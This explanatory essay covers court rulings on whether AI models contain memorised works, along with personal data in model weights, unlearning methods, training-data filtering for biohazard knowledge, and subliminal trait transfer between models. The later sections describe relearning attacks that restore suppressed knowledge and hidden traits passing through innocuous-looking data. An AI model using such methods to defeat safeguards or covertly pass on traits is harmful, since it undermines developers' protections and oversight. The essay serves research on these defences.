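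According to the judgment, a single training image has only a limited effect on the model's parameters. This is true of most images, but it is much less reassuring for an image that appears hundreds of times in the training data. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion, so the court's conclusion is more convincing for an ordinary photograph in Getty's library than as a general claim about image models.

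### Melodies in Suno

The Munich court applied its reasoning to a music generator, Suno, in a judgment reported on 31 July (Rath 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court's press release, reprinted as DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*, lists six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". This time the claim concerned the music, not the lyrics. GEMA had entered each song's original lyrics, title and a musical style into Suno, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court recognised the original songs in the output.

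The court held that the songs were "reproducibly contained" in two versions of Suno's model, which were stored on servers in Germany. It distinguished between a model that only takes information from its training data and one whose parameters also incorporate the content. It concluded from a comparison of the outputs with the training songs that the parameters of Suno's models had incorporated the songs' content.

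Suno objected that the prompts had narrowed the possible results so much that similarities were to be expected. Lyrics constrain a tune, since every syllable needs a note, but they still allow an enormous number of melodies. Their main effect here was probably to identify which song to produce. Testing the model with lyrics from songs released after its training would show how closely its tunes match the originals when only the words are available.

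The court again refused to apply the text and data mining exception to the model. According to Conventus Law, the court reads the exception as covering copies needed for analysis, such as converted files and back-ups, but not reproductions inside the model. The court also ruled on Suno's training in the United States, under American law. Two American courts had found that training on books was "fair use", which needs no permission. The Munich judges distinguished those cases because the training texts in them had not reached users to any substantial extent, whereas Suno produced music substantially similar to the originals. The judgment is not final.

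### Why the courts disagreed

| | GEMA v OpenAI | GEMA v Suno | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Text | Music | Images |
| Outputs used to show what the model contains | Near-exact lyrics | Recognisable songs | None, after Getty dropped its output claim |
| Legal question | Do the parameters reproduce the work in any form? | The same | Is the imported model an "infringing copy"? |
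| Answer | Yes | Yes | No |

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the evidence each court had. The German judges could compare specific outputs with specific songs, while the London judge had to rely mainly on a description of how the model worked. If GEMA had only explained gradient descent, it would have had little evidence that the model had memorised the nine sets of lyrics.

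The laws also differ. The German rule rests on a European directive that covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The British claim required Getty to prove that the model itself was an infringing copy. Getty might have lost even if it had shown that the model could generate near-exact copies of a few photographs, if the judge had still thought that weights able to generate an image do not store it.

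The type of model matters least. Suno generates sound, but the Munich court treated it like a language model. Memorisation is easier to prove with text because a match of several hundred words leaves little doubt. Image models can memorise too, but this is harder to prove because two photographs of the same footballer may be similar without any copying.

According to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the trial judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. Even a victory for Getty would leave questions about training and outputs open, because it had dropped those claims (see Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

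### The first case at the EU's highest court

A decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union could supersede the Munich court's reading of European law. The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles and Google's chatbot Gemini. Hong of Courthouse News reported that Google's lawyer accepted at the hearing that one cannot completely rule out a statistical system reproducing memorised text, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had done so with these articles.

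An Advocate General advises the Court before it decides. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026) discusses the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. Szpunar regards all questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He warns that his views on such questions will sometimes be only provisional.

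In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Advocate General takes the general position that the text and data mining exception allows developers to train on protected works. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) lists lawful access to the works and the absence of an opt-out by their owners as conditions of the exception. It adds that unusual cases may fail a further test, which protects the normal commercial use of a work and its owner's legitimate interests.

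A right to train a model does not necessarily include a right to keep what the model memorises. The Munich court accepted that the exception covers some copying for training, but held that it does not cover memorised works. If the Court of Justice extended the exception to copies inside a model, one of the main grounds for the Munich court's reasoning would no longer hold. But the opinion does not bind the Court, which may decide the case without answering the questions about training.

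### How easily can someone get the text out?

American courts have ruled on training but have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy of what it memorised. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to take a functional approach and treat a model as a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract from it.

Lemley and Cooper start from the US Copyright Act, which defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed". The work must be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. A digital file meets this condition although it looks nothing like a book, and a model's weights could meet it too if they reliably yield the work. However, the statute counts a work as "fixed" only if this is done by the author or with the author's authority. Read literally, this would mean that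 no unauthorised copy could exist. Courts have ignored the problem, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that the wording alone cannot settle the question.

Precedents are also of limited help. A compressed photograph may have lost some detail, but the file gives the same picture every time, whereas a model may produce a memorised passage on only some attempts. If the model contains a copy of the text, making or downloading the model is an act of copying, even if nobody ever asks for the text, though fair use might still excuse it. If the model only has information from which it can assemble the text when prompted, the output may infringe copyright although the model does not.

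Some researchers reject extraction as evidence of what a model contains. Haviv and colleagues compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system turns faint signals into something recognisable. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, since the model writes the text itself. They also argue that properly controlled experiments rule out the prompt as the source of the text. The second argument is a good answer when the prompt is a song's title, but it is less complete when the prompt is most of a chapter and the recovered passage is short, because the earlier text makes many continuations easier to guess.

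Lemley and Cooper themselves find the extraction test unsatisfying as policy, and their account of the technology shows why it would be awkward to apply. Better methods keep finding memorised text that older ones missed, so the same model, with unchanged weights, could legally count as containing no copy this year but as containing one next year. Extraction may also become easy if a company relies on a filter to hide a passage and then releases the weights publicly.

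Both worked on the study that extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama, and Lemley used to represent AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss. He had no clients as of July 2026.

### Once in ten attempts, once in a million

Suppose a model produces one 50-token passage from a novel in one attempt out of ten, and another in one out of a million. The chance of getting the first passage at least once is 65% in ten attempts and 99% in 44, so it is easy to extract by any ordinary standard. A court would still have to decide whether 50 tokens are a significant part of the novel, and whether it matters that the user had to type in the preceding page.

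The second passage would probably fail the test, because someone who made 1,000 attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Yet the model has very likely memorised it, unless it is a phrase that many other texts share. Passages from a novel published after Llama's training were billions of times less likely than this one to appear in the output.

In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that the probability must be high enough to rule out coincidence. They reject the idea that any probability above zero is enough, because a model gives some probability to every possible text, including books it has never seen. If ruling out coincidence were sufficient, the one-in-a-million passage could count as a copy. But they also imagine a jukebox that plays the requested song only some of the time, and say it has to work reliably enough. The passage might not meet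 that standard.

The odds also depend on how the user runs the model. Both figures assume that it draws its tokens at random, but a user of an open model can make it choose the most probable token every time, which changes the result:

| Passage of 50 tokens | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 random attempts | If the model always picks its top choice |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten, with every token at about 95% | Nearly 100% | Appears every time |
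| One in a million, with every token at about 76% | 0.1% | Appears every time |
| One in a million, because a single token is very improbable | 0.1% | Never appears |

In the middle row, the correct token is the most probable one at every step, but the small risks of departing from the text add up over 50 random draws. A passage that looks almost impossible to extract by random sampling can therefore be extracted on the first attempt by always choosing the most probable token. A court that asks whether extraction is straightforward would have to specify the prompts and settings, and whether it means extraction by an ordinary user or by an expert with the weights.

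### What authors can gain

A developer can resolve an author's complaint by blocking the passages concerned if only a model's outputs count legally as copies. If the model itself is a copy, blocking them is not enough, and the author can negotiate a licence from a much stronger position. Developers of open models have the most to lose, because they cannot control the settings others use or recall downloaded copies. Lemley and Cooper therefore include the survival of open-source business models among the stakes.

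This advantage would go mainly to writers of famous works. Meta trained Llama on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued the company. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B the novel's opening sentences, the model continued with a different story. It used the names "James Stark" and "Sandman Slim", which were not in the prompt, so it had encoded something about the book. But names and a general premise are a poor basis for saying that the model contains a copy of the novel.

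An author in Kadrey's position, whose book left hardly any of its wording in the model's weights, has to rely on the rules about training or on arguments about competition from AI-written books. Whether the model contains a copy doesn't affect whether the company should pay for using such a book.

### Personal data in the weights

Data protection authorities have faced a similar choice about whether to consider the form of the weights or what people can get out of them. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the first approach in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that language models store no personal data, so merely keeping a model does not fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to the paper, a tokenizer splits a name into fragments that identify nobody, and training leaves only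 mathematical relations between these fragments. The authority concluded that people have rights over the inputs and outputs of a chat system, but not over the model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took the second approach in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities have to assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data and the likelihood that queries would produce such data, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

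Research on factual recall is evidence against Hamburg's argument about fragments, because a model recombines the pieces of a name such as "Angela Merkel" and adds what it has learned about her. Hamburg's argument about the effort that some extraction attacks require is stronger. For an obscure person mentioned once in the training data, that effort may be so great that the risk would also be insignificant under the Board's test.

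The two positions lead to different results when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. Hamburg considers that the violation does not affect whether using the finished model is lawful. The Board says it may, unless the model has become anonymous, in which case the GDPR no longer applies to its operation.

The Board does not specify what probability counts as "insignificant", and a single threshold would be hard to defend. Suppose a model outputs someone's eight-digit telephone number once in a million attempts. A random guess would be right about once in 100 million, so the model has stored a little about the number but is almost useless for finding it. If the model output a 50-token passage from the person's medical file equally often, it would have stored most of the passage. The harm from disclosure and the number of people likely to try to extract the data would also differ.

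Later decisions have not resolved the disagreement. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but that case concerned training, not what the finished model contained. In September 2025, in EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice held that data with names removed is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. This favours judging a model by what someone can do with it rather than by what its weights look like. When a model links facts to a full name, identifying the person takes no special effort, because the user supplies the name.

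### When a model says something false about a person

In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. The answer stated that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, though he had never been accused of any crime. It also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. A reader who knew him could have recognised these details and believed the murder claim as well.

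A false statement like this can damage someone's reputation, work and family life. The person affected may never learn of it, since the answer appears in somebody else's private conversation. Suppose the statement turns up in one answer out of 1,000. If the person asks 20 times, they have about a 2% chance of seeing it. If 50,000 other people each ask about them once, about 50 will see it.

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In a database, a clerk can correct the entry in a person's record, and every later search returns the new value. A model has no such record to correct, and the experiments with rewriting facts showed that a change to the weights can correct one answer but leave the error in others. It can also alter the model's answers about similar subjects.

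A model that falsely accuses someone of a crime may not contain a false entry to correct. If the training texts contained the accusation, the model may have encoded it. But a model can also invent a crime by combining a name it has encoded little about with the kind of story that often follows such names in the news. Deleting every document about the person from the training data would not prevent this, and might make it more likely, because the model would have less correct information to draw on. In that case, the person needs the model to answer that it lacks the information.

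Erasure is similarly difficult. Removing a web page changes what a search engine finds but doesn't change a model that has already been trained. A company can filter its chatbot's answers, but a filter that blocks a name also blocks answers about everyone else with that name. It can also have the chatbot search the web before answering questions about people. noyb said that ChatGPT had stopped calling the man a murderer after OpenAI introduced such searches, but that the false information might still be in the model. On Hamburg's view, he could demand only that the false answers stop. Under the Board's test, he could also have a claim about the model itself if the information in it is personal data that someone is reasonably likely to extract.

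## Can encoded information be removed or kept out?

The worry in the Norwegian man's case was that information might remain in a model that no longer outputs it. The same worry arises whenever a developer tries to remove information from a model. Suppose a company wants its model to stop giving the birth year of a former drummer who has asked for privacy, and a user who then asks for the year gets no useful answer. The model may be refusing to give the year, it may still encode the year but no longer produce it in response to ordinary questions, or it may not encode the year at all.

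| State of the model | Plain question | Unusual wording or extra context | After retraining on other people's birth years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to give the year | Refusal | May give the year | May give the year |
| Can't easily reach the year | Wrong or empty answer | Usually still wrong | May give the year |
| Doesn't have the year | A guess | A guess | A guess |

Researchers call it suppression if the information stays in the weights and removal if it does not. Suppression may be enough to protect the drummer as long as the company runs the model itself and can monitor its use. It offers much less protection once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then change them.

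Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of mutual information:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the trained weights, U is the removal procedure, and Y is the fact. If the training texts had said that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1978 instead of 1975, the weights after a successful removal should not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require training many models on altered texts, so researchers instead try to recover the fact from the edited model.

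### What unlearning changes

The surest way to remove a text's influence is to retrain the model without it, but this is usually far too expensive. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts about the unwanted information and a "retain set" of texts on which the model should behave as before.

One family of methods raises the loss on the forget set. Gradient difference, a common version, minimises

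loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

If the model gave "1975" a probability of 0.9 after "Juan Carlos became King of Spain in", its loss on that token was 0.11. Pushing the probability down to 0.001 raises the loss to 6.91. The loss has no upper limit, so without the retain set the procedure could keep changing the weights until the model was useless. Two related methods train the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens, or to state wrong answers such as 1978. All three methods act on the output, and none specifies which weights should change. The easiest way to make "1975" improbable may be a small adjustment that overrides the fact without changing the weights that supply it. This can also happen when researchers edit single facts.

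Another family disrupts the activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction u and trains some of the layers so that, on the forget set, the running vector h moves towards a multiple of it:

loss = ‖h − c·u‖² + α × (change in the activations on the retain set)

The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the topic comes up. But the model has to detect the topic to produce that noise, and the weights that held the facts may be otherwise intact.

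Unlearning methods that work on the loss also tend to remove facts mainly for the wordings used in training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested them with paraphrases that the unlearning had not used, and 77–87% of the resulting models retained the facts. We would expect this if different wordings of a question use partly different neurons. Methods that alter the weights directly removed the facts across wordings but damaged other knowledge. Only 3 of 820 candidate models met the study's fixed limits on both problems and on a further check, though the study attributes this to the limits rather than to the methods.

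### Retraining on some facts to see whether others return

Asking a model about a fact in more ways can show that the fact is still there, but nobody can try every wording. Deeb and Roger therefore built a test around unrelated facts. One of their collections lists twentieth-century events and their years. Learning that Juan Carlos became king in 1975 doesn't help a model work out when Pac-Man came out.

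They divided each collection into five groups of 157 facts and unlearned all of them in Llama 3 8B, using ordinary sentences. Next they retrained the model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all, in the form of multiple-choice questions. Finally they tested it on the 157 facts they had held back. The measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

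For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities nearly intact. The retraining never mentioned the held-back facts, and the facts used in retraining do not imply them, so the answers must have come from the weights. The natural explanation is that unlearning had trained the model to generally avoid producing such facts, and that retraining reversed this.

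The recovery rate slightly overstates how much information came back, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%. That is 28 points above guessing, compared with the original's 35, or about 79%. By either measure, most of the information was still in the model.

Stronger unlearning did not help much, since retraining still restored most of the forgotten years even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. They also tried retraining on a model that they knew still contained the information. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the weights that had learned them could not change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell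 to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, which shows that retraining can detect hidden information, at least in this artificial case.

The results were different when the model had learned invented birthdays in a short extra round of training and the unlearning could change any layer. RMU again only hid the birthdays, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers may have removed them, since the recovery rate for both stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model scored about 95%, a recovery rate of 33% would mean that nothing was left. Many tests of unlearning use recently taught facts because they are easy to control, but Deeb and Roger warn that such tests can make a method look better than it would be on facts from pretraining.

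A low recovery rate does not prove that the information was removed, though. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring access to some facts would not restore access to the rest.

### Newer methods

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same test on newer methods. They found that a model's activations vary mostly along a few directions, that unlearning mainly moves the activations along those directions, and that retraining quickly moves them back. Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves these main directions out of the loss, so unlearning has to change the activations along the many directions in which they vary less. An earlier technique, CIR, filters the gradients in a similar way. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about computer security. The "MLP Breaking"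 method pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions.

| Method | General knowledge | Security questions after unlearning | Security questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 57.6% | |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

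The best combination ends only 6.6 points above guessing, compared with 29.6 for RMU, and loses almost no general knowledge. This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024. By the paper's own approximation, retraining also reverses changes along the small directions, but much more slowly. Xiao and colleagues also argue that retraining could never reliably restore these directions. The table covers only a limited amount of retraining, so it doesn't show whether the information is gone or would slowly return.

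*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can retain information that its outputs don't reveal. The researchers trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on texts in both languages, until the two sets of probabilities were nearly identical. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so something useful for Korean had survived in its weights.

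They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the same probabilities. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This suggests a way to turn suppression into something closer to removal: unlearn first, then train a fresh model on the outputs of the unlearned one. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller models. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from partly scrambled weights:

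starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The value of α sets how much of the unlearned model is replaced, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The strongest setting produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60–80% as much computing power. These results come from models of about 100 million parameters on simple tasks. The approach also improved resistance to relearning on a more realistic set of questions about hazardous subjects.

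### Leaving the information out of training

Because removal is so difficult, a developer can instead try to keep the information out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured success with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions whose answers are not dangerous themselves but come from the same fields as dangerous knowledge.

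Their filter started with a list of technical terms that a language model drew up from about 24,000 scientific documents. The strict version discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, removing 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final stage. A milder version passed such documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which judged whether the text concerned the hazardous topics, and this nearly halved the number of documents discarded at that stage. The full pipeline used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

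When a question gave no options to choose from, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still lacked most of the filtered knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about those topics, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not give the filtered models this knowledge, but it did restore it in models protected by "circuit breaking", a method that, like RMU, disrupts activations. We would expect this difference if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from acquiring it.

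305 million tokens is a small amount compared with the 550 billion the models had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power. A model without the knowledge needs a source to learn it from, but no training data can make the model permanently unable to learn.

Filtering had only minor effects on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were small by current standards and had no chat training, so the study cannot show how much filtering would harm a leading system's performance. The study also excluded virology and medical genetics from its measures of harmless knowledge because they overlapped too much with what the filter was meant to remove. Its finding of little harm therefore doesn't cover the subjects where we would most expect harm.

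Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered them well when the abstract came with the question, because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of safeguards withstood every test in the study. Training on deliberately false biology did not help, and often raised a filtered model's scores.

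Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Earlier studies found that filtering out abusive text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that detailed scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness can develop from almost any text.

### Who bears the cost

The public has a strong interest in keeping information that could help someone kill many people out of a model that anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies, and a single misuse could harm people who never used the model. But the same information has ordinary uses. One WMDP-Bio question is about which modified viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, which a student of gene therapy needs to know. Filtering out the topic to stop a rare attacker also removes it for students, doctors and vaccine researchers.

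A filtered model may also give worse safety advice. If a laboratory worker asks how to handle a pathogen, a model that lacks the information may give a plausible but wrong answer, which could cause an accident. If the model refused to answer, the worker would at least know to look elsewhere.

A filter protects the public less when people can easily find the information elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can supply the information to the model, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. By the same reasoning, removing textbook material does little to protect the public or to hinder students. Filtering makes most sense for specialised methods that few people need and that are hard to piece together from public sources. The case for discarding a twelfth of all documents because they contain two words from a list is much weaker.

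Companies that run their own models can do better by training a model without the hazardous material and adding that material to the prompt only for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. This works because a model can use a document it never trained on, which is otherwise the main weakness of filtering. The arrangement isn't available for open models, and it gives companies the power to decide who counts as trustworthy. The public cannot currently judge how well they would use that power. In 2025 several leading developers said they filtered their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

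### Working out what the texts no longer state

A filter of this kind judges one document at a time, but a fact can follow from many documents that each look harmless. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn such a fact. The researchers gave Paris the made-up name "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities, such as about 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance places City 50337 on a large circle around Sydney, a distance from a second city usually narrows it to two points, and a third picks out one of them. All the named cities were at least 2,000 km from Paris, so no single statement came close to revealing the answer. The researchers also added small errors to the distances.

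The training data had 25,225 examples for five hidden cities, about 5,000 for each. The model then had to answer questions without seeing the examples again and without writing out any reasoning. When asked which city a code name stood for, it answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. When asked to choose the typical food of the city's country from a list that included food from neighbouring countries, it put 57% of its probability on the right answer. Since no example named the city or mentioned food, the model must have combined the distances in the examples with geography it had already learned.

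Another experiment trained models on the results of single coin tosses. One toss gives almost no evidence of whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, and telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Models trained on the more biased coin still consistently gave 80% a higher probability when asked about the coin.

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. It failed on more complicated patterns, and the training data was almost entirely relevant clues, whereas real clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. They thought models of the time were unlikely to acquire dangerous knowledge this way. The results of *Deep Ignorance* support this view, but only for one small model, which did not reconstruct the missing biology from the 90% of documents that remained. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, however, and both are now old, so newer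 models may do better still. A developer who removes every explicit statement of a fact should still test whether the model can state it.

The same problem applies to the drummer's birth year. A company might delete every page that gives the year but keep one article about his fortieth birthday party and another that says the party took place the year his band broke up.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

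A person with a globe could work out the answer from scattered distances, but in "subliminal learning" a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an example in which a preference for owls appeared to pass from one model to another.

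In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

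Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. For example, a model might have only two weights, a and b, both starting at 0, with a + b as its tendency to write high numbers and b as its preference for owls. Making the teacher prefer owls sets b to 1, which also raises its tendency to write high numbers to 1. When a student with the same starting weights learns to match the teacher's numbers, training raises both of its weights equally to 0.5, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student's preference for owls were a − b instead, the same training would leave it at 0. Their mathematical analysis makes a similar argument for real networks, and in their experiments the effect did not carry over between models with different origins.

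*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the basic effect, but found it strong in Qwen2.5 7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Qwen students named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 78% of replies after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But when the teacher's favourite was the elephant, dog or tiger, Qwen became less likely to name that animal. The training also disturbed the model more generally, since only about half of its replies about animals were still clean one-word answers.

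Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile product of training through small adapters. In Qwen, training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the model's chance of producing "wolf" from 8.9% to 50.4% with a medium-sized adapter. The effect was weaker with much smaller or larger adapters and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that came before the conversation, and the 50.4% figure fell to 12.9% without the instructions used in training.

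Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute both the claim about adapters and the need for a common origin. They produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Because it exists in several versions, they could vary the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain in those runs.

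| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The teacher and student do not strictly need a common origin, but without one the effect is usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, in which training on the numbers gives the student a direction in activation space that is partly specific to the teacher's model.

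A developer could hardly catch this by inspecting the data. When Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, lists that matched the teacher's only in the overall frequency of each number still passed on 40–92% of the effect. The use of different models may explain part of the contrast, but a difference too slight to show in one list can also add up over 10,000 lists, as a coin's bias does over many tosses. Checking the student for the teacher's trait isn't enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), some other trait, often a closely related one, increased more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 evaluations.

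These experiments concern preferences, and none of the replications tested whether training on numbers can pass on a body of facts. A favourite animal takes only a few bits to specify, while a language or a laboratory method takes far more. That may be why the fresh students in Lee and colleagues' experiments did not pick up the Korean their teachers had suppressed. A developer who distils an unlearned model has good reason to start the student from new random weights, since a student that starts as a copy of the teacher may already contain the information the developer wants to exclude.
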